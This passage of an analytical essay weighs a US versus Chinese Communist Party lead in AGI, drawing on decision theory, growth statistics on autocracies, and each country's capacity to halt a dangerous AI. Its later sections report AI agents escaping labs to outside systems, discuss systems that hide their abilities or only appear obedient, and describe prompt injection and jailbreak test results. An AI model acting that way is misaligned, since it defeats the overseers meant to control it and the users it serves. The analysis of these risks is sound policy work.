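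The most damaging reply uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's own conclusion that a near-best future is very hard to reach. If that is right, a well-meaning ruler with great power will usually fail to reach it. The ruler might abolish poverty and war and still be wrong about digital minds or population size. Most of the futures people imagine under a benevolent singleton would then belong in the middling outcome, and B's 19% chance of the best one would be far too high.

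This weakens the case for the gamble without refuting it. If the best outcome is worth +1,000 and the worst −100, B's chance of the best outcome needs to be only about 0.9 percentage points higher than A's to make up for its chance of the worst being six points higher. If the worst is −1,000, B needs a 6.5-point advantage. The case for gambling on a CCP lead depends on a small, unmeasurable difference in the chance of an extremely good future, and the case against it depends just as heavily on how bad the worst outcome would be.

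### Variance or ignorance

So far the probabilities under B have described China, but they could instead describe an observer's uncertainty about China. An American might be sure that the party's structure fully determines the result but not know what that structure is. She might think there is a 19% chance that it guarantees +100, a 74% chance of +40 and a 7% chance of −100. Her probabilities would match lead B exactly, but all the variance would come from her not knowing the structure.

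The total variance in an observer's forecast is the average variance within each hypothesis about how a country works plus the variance between the hypotheses' means. Better understanding shrinks only the second part. A person who maximises expected value can treat both parts alike when making a single choice that cannot wait, but only the second part can justify further study of how the country works.

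If the American is uncertain about China because she lacks information, she has a reason to learn more. If she could find out the truth before choosing, she would choose the CCP lead in the 19% of cases where it guarantees +100 and lead A in all others, which would raise her expected value from 41.6 to about 52.7. She could not make this gain if the outcome were truly unpredictable, because no amount of study would reveal it in advance.

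Which country's lead seems more uncertain also depends on what the observer knows. A Chinese observer who knows the CCP well and finds Washington baffling could assign the fatter tails to an American lead, and reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning. One commenter under Tomás B.'s post admitted to being unable to reason well about the party's internal ideologies and conflicts. The commenter thought people in this position expect an American AGI to follow liberal rules that restrain the strong, and attribute to China the belief that the powerful may do as they like, "since they cannot tell". People who dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones, an attitude called ambiguity aversion, may prefer the government they understand, but that preference gives someone who understands the other government no reason to agree.

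The argument from variance works only if one country's outcomes would still look more spread out to someone who knew both countries well. One possible reason is the number of people who make the decisions. If 100 people decide independently and with equal weight, the average of their choices has a hundredth of the variance of one person's choice. A commenter in the same thread used this idea against robo's remark that countries vary more within themselves than between each other. The commenter argued that individual differences can average out in large groups, so 100 random Americans writing a constitution for an AI would predictably care more about political self-determination than 100 random Chinese people. Another commenter answered that no bureaucracy is a random sample, and that 100 Google employees would not answer like 100 random Americans. Averaging also fails when colleagues copy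 one another or defer to a superior. A country with many independent decision-makers might still be steadier than one with a single ruler, but only the record of actual governments can show how large the effect is.

### Whether the comparison has an answer

Every ranking so far has depended on definite numbers. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, denies that people can justify such numbers for choices that affect the whole future. One of his examples in *2. Why intuitive comparisons of large-scale impact are unjustified* (2025) is the race between the United States and China. Trying to help the United States win might worsen the competition, and people who once thought an American victory was clearly better have become less sure.

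DiGiovanni proposes that the expected value of such a strategy is an interval from a to b instead of a single number. The strategy is better than a guaranteed a and worse than a guaranteed b. It is incomparable with any guaranteed value in between, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. The interval means that the evidence and the person's principles do not determine a single number, not that there is a true but unknown number inside it.

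Incomparability differs from a tie. If two options are exactly equal, a small improvement to one makes it the better choice, but incomparable options remain incomparable after such an improvement. In the running example, suppose we have no reason to pick any particular value between +100 and +1,000 for the best outcome, or between −100 and −1,000 for the worst. A is far ahead under some of these values and B under others, so adding one point to A would not help anyone choose.

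Wide intervals do not always prevent a comparison. DiGiovanni notes that people know the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing either height exactly. He thinks people can trust rough judgements in everyday matters because they understand how things work and have a record of success. They have neither when judging what superintelligence will do to civilisation. In an example he borrows from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, medieval people who wanted to improve the distant future might have spread Christianity by force and overlooked the value of science. More recently, in 2024, many people who were worried about AI grew sympathetic to a government takeover of American AGI projects, so that the country could outcompete China. But if China was unlikely to have enough computing power to compete anyway, the main effect of a takeover might have been to make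 it easier for someone to seize power with AI.

One objection is that the best forecasters predict wars and elections better than chance without understanding every cause. DiGiovanni replies that these events depend on fairly familiar social forces, and that skilled forecasters' estimates of the danger from AI differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate. Another objection is that a hunch only slightly better than chance should break the tie between strategies. He answers that there is no tie, and that the hunch is one more piece of evidence whose proper weight nobody knows. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in the next essay of the series, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, that people who care about everyone equally should therefore suspend judgement between strategies.

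DiGiovanni's conclusion may be too strong. People have overlooked important considerations before, which is a good reason to be less confident, but it does not obviously follow that a known reason has no weight. If one government protects engineers who report accidents and the other punishes them, that counts in favour of the first, even though unknown effects might outweigh it. DiGiovanni would reply that a reason can count for something without settling the overall comparison.

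He thinks people can still choose for reasons that don't depend on the good of the whole future. An American may prefer an American lead for the sake of her family, or because she thinks it wrong to help a government that imprisons its critics. She can hold either reason without believing that an American lead is better for the world.

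## Whether autocracies have more variable outcomes

The second premise of the argument from variance is that a CCP lead makes both very bad and very good outcomes more likely. Nobody can observe how countries fare after building AGI, so the evidence has to come from how governments have handled other things. Economists have mostly compared economic growth rates, which they can measure for nearly every country over long periods.

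### How errors average out

In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, the economist Raaj Sah (1991) offers an explanation of why autocracies should be more volatile. He starts by observing that all rulers make mistakes and that nobody can fully judge their ability before they take office. In his account, a society is more centralised when fewer people share authority over its policies. He compares that authority to a fortune divided equally among investment managers who act independently. Many managers earn the same expected return as one, but with less volatility, because their errors partly cancel out. A centralised society may get a Lee Kuan Yew, who oversaw Singapore's rise to wealth, or an Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda.

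Sah's managers act independently, but politicians often don't. Suppose that n people share a decision and the outcome is the average of their choices. Each choice has variance σ², and any two choices have correlation ρ, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The variance of the outcome is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

This is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n². With nine deciders and ρ = 0, the standard deviation falls to a third of σ. With ρ = 0.5, it falls only to about three quarters of σ, and it stays above 0.7σ however many deciders there are. A ruling committee whose members all defer to their leader has ρ = 1, so it is as volatile as the leader alone. The same is true of a legislature whose majority always votes as the president wishes.

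The formula fits policies that result from bargaining among many people, but it fits less well when one person wins the whole office, as in a presidential election, and can then decide alone.

Sah considered two arguments for centralisation. The first is that a single authority can coordinate better, though he noted that coordination takes time and that messages get distorted. The second is that it can select its few decision-makers with great care, as imperial China did through examinations for two thousand years. Tomás B.'s respect for the intelligence of China's governing class is a modern version of this second argument. Sah replied that candidates learn to pass whatever test they face, and that selection methods change more slowly than the abilities a society needs. A larger and more varied group is more likely to include someone with the right ability when nobody can foresee what that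 ability will be. This reply has some force for AGI, because the technology has no precedent.

Sah thought that one bad dictator could damage a society so badly that it would perform poorly for many years afterwards. In that case, volatility also lowers the society's long-run average performance.

### Growth in autocracies and democracies

Evidence from many countries supports Sah's idea. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates differ more among autocracies than among democracies, and fluctuate more within each autocracy. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. According to Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, the variance they found was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships, so the standard deviation was about twice as large.

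Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used a much longer record, covering 184 countries and reaching back to 1789. He calculated each country's average yearly growth in income per person for every decade:

| Growth per year over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 3.2 | 2.1 |
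| Upper limit of the worst 10% of decades | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| Upper limit of the worst 5% of decades | −2.7% | −0.5% |

An economy that shrinks by 2.7% a year loses about a quarter of its size in a decade. In one of every 20 decades under autocracy, the economy shrank by at least that much.

The standard deviation in autocracies was about one and a half times that in democracies, a smaller difference than Almeida and Ferreira found. Democracies also had higher average growth, which would be enough reason to prefer them on these figures. But the raw averages cover different periods and different kinds of country, since autocracies were more common in the 19th century, when growth was slow nearly everywhere.

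To reduce this problem, Knutsen compared countries with themselves over time, allowing for income and for worldwide good and bad years. Autocracy then added about five percentage points to the chance that the economy would be shrinking five years later, against a base rate of 34%. The link with volatility was weaker. It was no longer statistically significant when he classified countries as either democratic or autocratic, although it remained significant on a finer scale of democracy. Lasting features of particular countries therefore account for part of the difference.

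Yearly figures are also a limited guide to irreversible events. Cuberes and Jerzmanowski (2008) point out in *Democracy, Diversification, and Growth Reversals* that the usual measure of volatility mixes short-lived ups and downs with lasting changes of course. A country may have many recessions and still end up as rich as a steadier one. Growth over several decades is more relevant, and it also varies more among autocracies. Between 1950 and 2000, according to Knutsen, average growth in the more autocratic countries ranged from about −2% a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo to nearly 6% in Taiwan. In the more democratic countries, it ranged from about 0.5% in Venezuela to 5% in Botswana. The difference remains when richer countries are excluded, and it is especially clear for closed autocracies, a category that includes China.

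### China's kind of autocracy

"Autocracy" covers both one-man dictatorships and governments run by large, organised parties. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates personalist autocracies, where an individual or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, where a party, an army or a legislature limits the ruler. Across 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. Growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

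*The Personalist Penalty* mainly tests average growth, not how much growth varies. It found that institutionalised autocracies grew about as fast as democracies, and that where autocracies did worse, the slower growth was concentrated in personalist regimes. This penalty appeared clearly in only three of the seven main combinations of measures. Researchers also disagree about which regimes are personalist, and only some measures classify Mao Zedong's China that way.

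Blattman and colleagues describe China after Mao as relatively institutionalised but write that Xi Jinping has systematically removed checks on his power. China abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022. China still has a large, disciplined party and a capable state, which personalist dictatorships often lack, but its top leadership has moved towards the personalist type. In terms of the formula, many officials still take part in decisions, but their errors are more closely correlated when they all follow one man.

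This classification has little effect on the claim about spread, since both types of autocracy vary more than democracies, but it matters more for average growth. Knutsen found that single-party autocracies grow about one percentage point a year faster than personalist ones, and that growth rises with the strength of party organisation. China's economic success under an organised party is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do under a single dominant leader. Blattman and colleagues' data also end before Xi took power.

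### Leaders, systems and shocks

Outcomes can vary widely for several reasons, but the argument from variance requires that a good ruler or ruling system can produce exceptionally good results, because a benevolent singleton is impossible otherwise. The development economist William Easterly doubts that growth figures support this. His draft paper *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011) compares three explanations for the variation: good and bad autocrats may produce good and bad growth, some autocratic systems may be better than others, or democracies may cope better with shocks from outside politics, such as a fall in commodity prices.

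To test the first explanation, he divided the variance of yearly growth into two parts:

total variance = variance between leaders' averages + average variance within leaders' terms.

If individual autocrats made most of the difference, growth would be fairly steady under each one and change when a new one took over. Easterly used two sets of data on leaders, and a smaller sample from each in which every country had records for the same years. The share of the variance that lay between leaders was:

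| Sample | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| 150 countries, 1858–2004 | 45% | 55% |
| 107 countries, 1952–1999 | 29% | 55% |
| 50 countries, 1960–2004 | 29% | 55% |
| 75 countries, 1962–1999 | 59% | 54% |

Easterly concludes that variation within autocrats' terms "swamps" variation between them. This fits the samples with 29%, but not the one with 45%, and the last sample contradicts it. Even these shares exaggerate the importance of leaders, because a few lucky years can raise the average of someone who governs briefly. When Easterly simulated growth as if leaders made no difference, autocrats' averages in the 107-country sample still had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 in the real data. In the 150-country sample the figures were 4.0 and 5.7, so real differences between rulers could explain more of the variation there.

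He rejects the second explanation because lasting differences between countries account for only about a tenth of the variance in autocracies. He thinks the third fits best but could not confirm it. Autocracies are also more likely to be poor, depend on commodity exports, have civil wars and keep unreliable statistics, all of which are associated with volatile growth. When he controlled for all these factors, autocracy no longer had a statistically significant effect, though it did when he controlled for fewer.

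The best evidence against Easterly comes from the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken. They studied leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the state of the economy. Growth changed significantly after autocrats died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but not after democratic leaders died. A difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. The effects were larger for autocrats who faced fewer constraints.

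Easterly accepts that these effects are real but thinks they fade too quickly to explain growth miracles. After 51 such deaths, about 65% of the gap between a country's growth and the world average disappeared within five years. Singapore, by contrast, grew three to four percentage points faster than the world average for decades.

Easterly's division of variance counts any change in growth during one leader's rule as variation within a term, even if that leader caused it. He does not discuss this weakness. Suppose a ruler's policies lead to growth of 6%, −18%, 6% and 14% in four successive years, while his successor has steady growth of 2%. Both average 2%, so none of the variance lies between leaders, although the first ruler may have caused all of it. The division is therefore a poor test of whether one person with unchecked power can cause a disaster, though it is a good test of whether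 some autocrats are consistently better than others.

The evidence from growth thus gives more support to the claim that autocracies are prone to very bad outcomes than to the claim that they are prone to very good ones. If autocracies vary more because they handle shocks badly, the arrival of AGI could be such a shock, and a CCP lead would then be more dangerous. But handling shocks badly would give no reason to expect a benevolent ruler to use AGI unusually well.

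Successful autocracies are also easier to remember than failed ones. Of 89 developing autocracies that Easterly examined from 1960 to 2008, nine averaged growth above 4% a year and ten averaged below −0.5%. Nine of the ten fast-growing countries were autocracies, but only about one autocracy in ten grew that fast. The New York Times published about 42,000 articles on the average autocratic success and 5,700 on the average failure.

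### China since 1949

Under CCP rule, China has had both a catastrophe and a boom that few countries have matched. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into communes and moved labour from farming to making steel. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao removed him. Few other leaders dared to object after that, so although many people formally had a say in decisions, fear led them to make almost identical choices.

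Easterly's method can miss disasters like the famine. The famine happened in the middle of Mao's rule, between periods of growth, so the method would count it as variation within his term.

China's recovery after 1978 is the usual evidence that autocracies can also produce unusually good outcomes. Deng Xiaoping let farmers profit from what they grew, and the government later opened much of the economy to private business and foreign trade. China had been poorer than the average country in sub-Saharan Africa, and within a few decades it became a middle-income country and the world's largest manufacturer. Sceptics reply that the Communist Party had mainly stopped doing great harm, and that growth from such a low base was to be expected. That reply is incomplete, since Russia also dropped central planning and its economy collapsed in the 1990s. But South Korea and Taiwan grew at similar rates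 to China, first under right-wing dictators and then as democracies, so rapid growth did not require communist rule or even autocracy.

To the extent that the boom was a recovery from Mao's policies, China could grow so fast because earlier rulers had kept it so poor. An irreversible disaster with AGI would allow no such recovery, so China's growth after 1978 does not show that a CCP lead would balance a high risk of catastrophe with an equally high chance of a wonderful outcome.

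The one-child policy, which the party introduced around 1980 and ended in 2015, is a harder case. Most of the fall in births came before the policy, though critics blame it for China's shrinking workforce. The average number of children per woman dropped from about six in 1970 to 2.7 in 1977. During those years officials in most areas raised the minimum age of marriage to 23 for women and 25 for men in the countryside, and to 25 and 28 in cities. Deng's government later relaxed these rules and adopted the one-child policy partly to stop births from rising again. Officials allowed many exceptions, especially in villages. Fertility also fell to very low levels elsewhere in East Asia without such a policy, so the one-child policy probably explains only a small part of China's present decline.

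This conclusion excuses the party less than it may seem to. The marriage rules of the 1970s were also coercive, and the later policy included mass sterilisations, whatever its effect on births. That policy lasted about 35 years, under four successive leaders. Sah's mechanism explains how one person's error can become national policy, but not why later leaders kept the policy for so long. A system with lasting errors can do great harm even when its yearly figures look steady.

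Defenders of the party can argue that the Great Leap Forward was a well-intentioned mistake that a better-informed government would not repeat. Experience has made another famine of that kind unlikely, but it offers much less protection against mistakes with a technology no government has used before.

### American conduct abroad

Nothing the United States has done to its own citizens in the past century compares with the Great Leap Forward. But foreigners cannot vote in American elections and can seldom sue in American courts. Presidents have also kept many operations abroad secret from most of Congress and the press. Very few people make the decisions in such cases, so Sah's mechanism predicts volatile results.

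The record is consistent with that prediction. American agencies helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and worked to remove Patrice Lumumba, the elected prime minister of Congo, in 1960. The United States also backed the Indonesian army in 1965 and 1966, while soldiers and militias killed at least 500,000 people they accused of being communists. But the United States also paid for much of Western Europe's recovery after 1945 and protected Japan and South Korea while they became rich democracies.

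Open debate has not always prevented disasters either. In October 2002, after months of public argument, Congress voted by large majorities in both houses to authorise the invasion of Iraq. Most legislators relied on the same false intelligence about Iraqi weapons, so they tended to make the same mistake, and having hundreds of people vote gave little protection against it.

Studies of growth leave out this part of the American record because they measure how governments affect their own economies. They may even attribute some of its results to autocracy. Congo and Taiwan are at the extremes of Knutsen's comparison for 1950 to 2000. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Congo for three decades with American support, and Taiwan developed with American military protection and aid. American policy contributed to both outcomes, though it did not determine them, and both count as variance among autocracies.

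China has rarely overthrown distant governments, though it invaded Vietnam in 1979 and supported the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. But for most of its history the People's Republic lacked the means to intervene far from its borders, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would act with far more power. For a citizen of a third country, the relevant comparison is between China's limited record abroad and an American record that includes interventions that rescued some countries and devastated others. The growth figures for democracies are of little use in making that comparison.

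### From many countries to two

The studies of growth describe the spread across dozens of autocracies, whereas the argument from variance concerns only China. Much of that spread comes from differences between countries that are already known in China's case. For example, China has a large and diverse economy, and Easterly found that growth is steadier in populous countries and in those that depend less on commodity exports. The range of plausible outcomes for China should therefore be narrower than the range across all autocracies.

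The United States may also be too unusual a democracy for the comparison to hold. In Easterly's data, the drop in variance comes almost entirely from countries with democracy scores between 8 and 10 on a scale from −10 to 10. The scale is crude at the top. When Easterly wrote in 2011, the United States had a score of 10 for every year since 1871, including the decades when southern states prevented most Black citizens from voting. The scale's compilers later lowered the American score to 8 in 2016 and to 5 in 2020, below the 8-to-10 group. The evidence that democracies are steadier does not clearly apply to the United States when its institutions are that weak. Nor would it clearly apply if AI removed the checks that make democracies steadier.

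AGI may also involve unusually few decision-makers in both countries. A president and a handful of company executives could make the most important decisions in secret and within months, before legislatures or courts had time to act. American economic policy is steady partly because thousands of people in government and business shape it over many years, so American decisions about AGI could be less steady.

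Even with a reliable figure for the difference in spread, how much likelier extreme outcomes are would depend on the shape of the distributions. Suppose outcomes under both leads have the same average, and the standard deviation under a CCP lead is one and a half times as large, as in Knutsen's data. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, a result at least two standard deviations below the average, measured by the larger standard deviation, is about 17 times as likely under a CCP lead as under a US lead. If both distributions have fat tails, so that the chance of a deviation falls only with the cube of its size, the same result is about three and a half times as likely. We cannot tell from growth figures which shape applies to an event that has never happened.

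The record therefore supports only a weak version of the second premise. Concentrated power has made disasters more likely, and one of the worst happened in China. This is a reason to expect a somewhat higher risk of very bad outcomes under a CCP lead, at least for people in China. It is much weaker evidence about how either country would treat people outside its borders, and it gives little support to the claim that a CCP lead also offers a better chance of an exceptionally good future.

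## Who would stop a dangerous system

If nobody can control AGI, it hardly matters which country builds it. A system that escapes from a laboratory in Hangzhou would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escapes in San Francisco. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

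If control is easy, the developer's nationality also matters little, because even a careless developer would manage it. The choice of leader affects the risk of losing control only if control is neither easy nor impossible, so that extra care can prevent a disaster or people notice the danger early enough to switch the system off. One participant in the forum discussion on China and existential risk divided a common argument for an American lead into three claims: people can control a superintelligence built with current methods, doing so takes some extra money and time, and American laboratories are much more likely to spend it. The participant found the third claim reasonable but the first unlikely.

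Taking care beforehand and halting a system at the last moment are separate defences. For a halt, somebody has to notice the danger and report it, and a person with enough authority has to act. The chance of a halt is therefore a product:

P(halt) = P(someone notices) × P(they report it) × P(the authority acts on the report)

A government that is more willing to stop a dangerous system may still stop it less often if its people are less likely to notice and report the danger. Suppose one government would act on 90% of reports, but its people have only a 50% chance of noticing the danger and a 50% chance of reporting it if they do. It would stop the system 22.5% of the time. Suppose another would act on only 40% of reports, but its people have an 80% chance of noticing the danger and an 80% chance of reporting it if they do. It would stop the system 25.6% of the time.

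### The party's fear of rivals

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, gave the main reason to expect China to be better at stopping a dangerous system. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he thinks the Communist Party is afraid somebody abroad, in China or even in its own ranks will use AI to take its power. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he expected to be in charge of AI, said in a Davos speech that China must invest in AI but cannot go all out "without knowing what the brakes are". Shih expected the party to give people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI the job of stopping the system if necessary. He was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters could already "pull the plug", because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

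The June 2026 essay on LessWrong built on this interview. Its writer argued that a party preoccupied with keeping power would see a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a threat of invasion. On this view, that preoccupation is the party's worst trait, but it makes the party more trustworthy when an AI obeys nobody. The writer expected the US government to leave private companies alone until a public outcry forced it to act.

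The motive is believable, and the party has more direct authority over companies than an American president has. But Shih inferred from the practice of other companies that DeepSeek has such a team. When Patel asked what would make the team act, Shih gave the example of a model that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could control it. People who watch for forbidden content could easily overlook a system that hides its abilities from its makers but writes nothing forbidden.

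Shih was also talking mostly about people who might use AI against the party. A ruler can guard against them by choosing loyal staff and limiting access, but neither measure helps against a system that only appears obedient. And a party that wants to keep power has a strong reason to build powerful AI, which could be the best tool for keeping power that any government has had.

A company can shut down a model only on its own computers. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

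### What Chinese officials look for

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese document on "AI safety" may be about hacking, forbidden speech or loss of control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals constrain companies and scientists, and that key parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

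China's binding rules on AI mostly concern content and harm to users. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and pass a security assessment if their service could sway public opinion. In 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued detailed requirements that list 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of copyright, but not loss of control. More recently, China has banned AI partners for minors.

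Chinese officials address loss of control mainly in documents that lack legal force. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 released in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. That report mainly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. It also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These ways to intervene, so far only recommended, are the closest thing in these documents to Ding's brakes.

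According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of AGI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. This is evidence against the idea that Beijing already treats uncontrollable AI as a rival. The think tank does not speak for Xi Jinping, but its experts would probably have ranked the danger higher if fear of a rival intelligence were driving policy.

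Chinese agencies have responded faster to dangers that already exist. *AI Safety in China #26* describes their warnings about an AI agent called OpenClaw. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of malicious plug-ins, web pages with hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data, and agents that misread what users want. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a guide titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. So Chinese security agencies can study a new kind of system and warn the public about it. But warning about a product that anyone can download is easier than reporting a failure in a project the leadership supports.

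China also has experts who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, though its safety research community is smaller than the American one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that CnAISDA, a body that represents Chinese AI safety institutions abroad, had raised the standing of experts who seem genuinely concerned about these risks, and that a speech by Xi suggested they might be influencing the leadership. In July 2026 Xi attended the country's main AI conference for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. That month Concordia AI also published a new edition of its survey of Chinese safety work and launched the second version of a platform that monitors the risks of the most advanced models.

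Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. China Media Project quotes the researcher Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. CAICT, a state think tank, tests models for safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the think tank invites companies to register, so a company that fears a bad result can presumably decline.

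### Bad news and the pressure to catch up

A worried engineer in China would have to warn officials rather than the public, according to the June 2026 essay, because the state has punished people who made true bad news public. This can work if the official who receives the warning wants to hear it. The essay cites the Chernobyl disaster and expresses the fear that officials inside companies would ignore a problem, or fix it only superficially, when the pressure to win was high.

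Relying on one trusted official to stop a dangerous system is also risky because that official may have poor judgement. Shih said in his interview that some senior officials have shown poor judgement but rise because Xi trusts them, perhaps because they depend on him so heavily. He thought Ding was one of the better people in the leadership to put in charge of AI, but a successor could be much worse.

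Would the party stop while it was behind? The June 2026 essay offers three signs that it would accept delay:

- The government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. If companies cannot dismiss the workers, they save less by buying AI.
- China has largely declined to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, although the United States now allows their sale.
- Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with the highest estimate of Chinese government funding, $56 billion, China spent only about a quarter as much.

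None of these is a decision to stop a dangerous system. The rulings slow the use of AI in offices and factories, so they are weak evidence about research. China is declining H200s to build its own chip industry, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That sacrifices speed now to compete better later. The gap in spending may reflect a shortage of chips and capital as much as caution. Still, the three signs suggest that the party ranks some goals above catching up quickly, and keeping AI under control could become one of them.

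Patel cited evidence on the other side. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Chinese technology companies rushed to adopt its model, and Xi met its founder and called for faster progress. Shih agreed that the party would invest heavily in AI. In the racing model discussed earlier, a follower can win only by taking more risk than the leader. If China led, it would escape that pressure, but an American rival would probably be close behind.

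### American brakes

Leading American laboratories have set out more detailed criteria than Chinese ones for judging a system too dangerous. Their safety frameworks list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the steps it will take if a system has them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates companies' safety practices, found such frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

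These frameworks leave the decision with people who have a commercial interest in going ahead. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. xAI has no procedure linking a breached safety threshold to a release decision.

American companies have also weakened their promises. Anthropic had pledged not to train a more powerful system unless its safety measures were adequate, but it dropped that pledge in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or withdrew similar promises to pause on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI now support the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute noted that these proposals do not specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who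 would judge.

These arrangements were tested in 2026, when agents from American laboratories reached real computer systems outside the laboratories. Some laboratories then paused training, which shows that American companies will accept delays after something has gone wrong. But the agents had already got out, even though the companies had some of the most developed safety practices in the world. If Chinese laboratories reported no similar incidents, that would be weak evidence that they are safer, because they disclose less and their systems are less capable.

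Having several independent laboratories makes a danger easier to notice but harder to stop. If five groups each have a 30% chance of spotting a problem, and their chances are independent, at least one will spot it 83% of the time. But if three companies each have an 80% chance of stopping, again independently, all three will stop only 51% of the time. One company that carries on may be enough to cause a disaster, so the errors do not average out as they do in Sah's account of economic policy. A government order can stop every company at once. Under CCP rule, a single judgement at the top, right or wrong, would apply to every company, which gives some support to the argument from variance.

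The US government can also give such orders and has done so. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. It later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. These actions count against the June 2026 essay's claim that the government would stand aside until the public is furious. However, the department used its export powers, which are meant to limit who gets a technology. An order against release might not stop a company from running the system internally, where a loss of control could begin.

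American law does less to prevent that. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, so the law is more directly relevant than China's content rules. It punishes violations with fines but gives nobody the power to halt training. New York and Illinois have passed related laws. The AI safety accord between the White House and leading companies is voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking it.

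President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also that "we have to watch it". American voters can help change who would decide whether to stop a dangerous system. Trump's successor could take a different view, and so could Congress, where the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. One Democratic member, Yassamin Ansari, has already called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

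### How the laboratories compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The experts included Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3, which corresponds to an A+. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI. These are the results for the American and Chinese companies:

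| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C− | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |

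The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese companies about 0.7. But the best American company is two points ahead of the worst, nearly twice the difference between the national averages. The safety of an American lead would therefore depend a lot on whether Anthropic or xAI was in front. No company did well on existential safety, the subject closest to loss of control.

The index probably exaggerates the national gap somewhat. It relies on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company gets a poor grade. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute tried to correct for differences between the countries by giving the graders an explanation of Chinese regulation. It attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to that regulation rather than to their own efforts. None of the three had published a safety framework,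 and the index described leaving such matters entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

Tests of the models themselves depend less on disclosure. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. That result has some bearing on control, because an owner has less control over an agent that a stranger can redirect.

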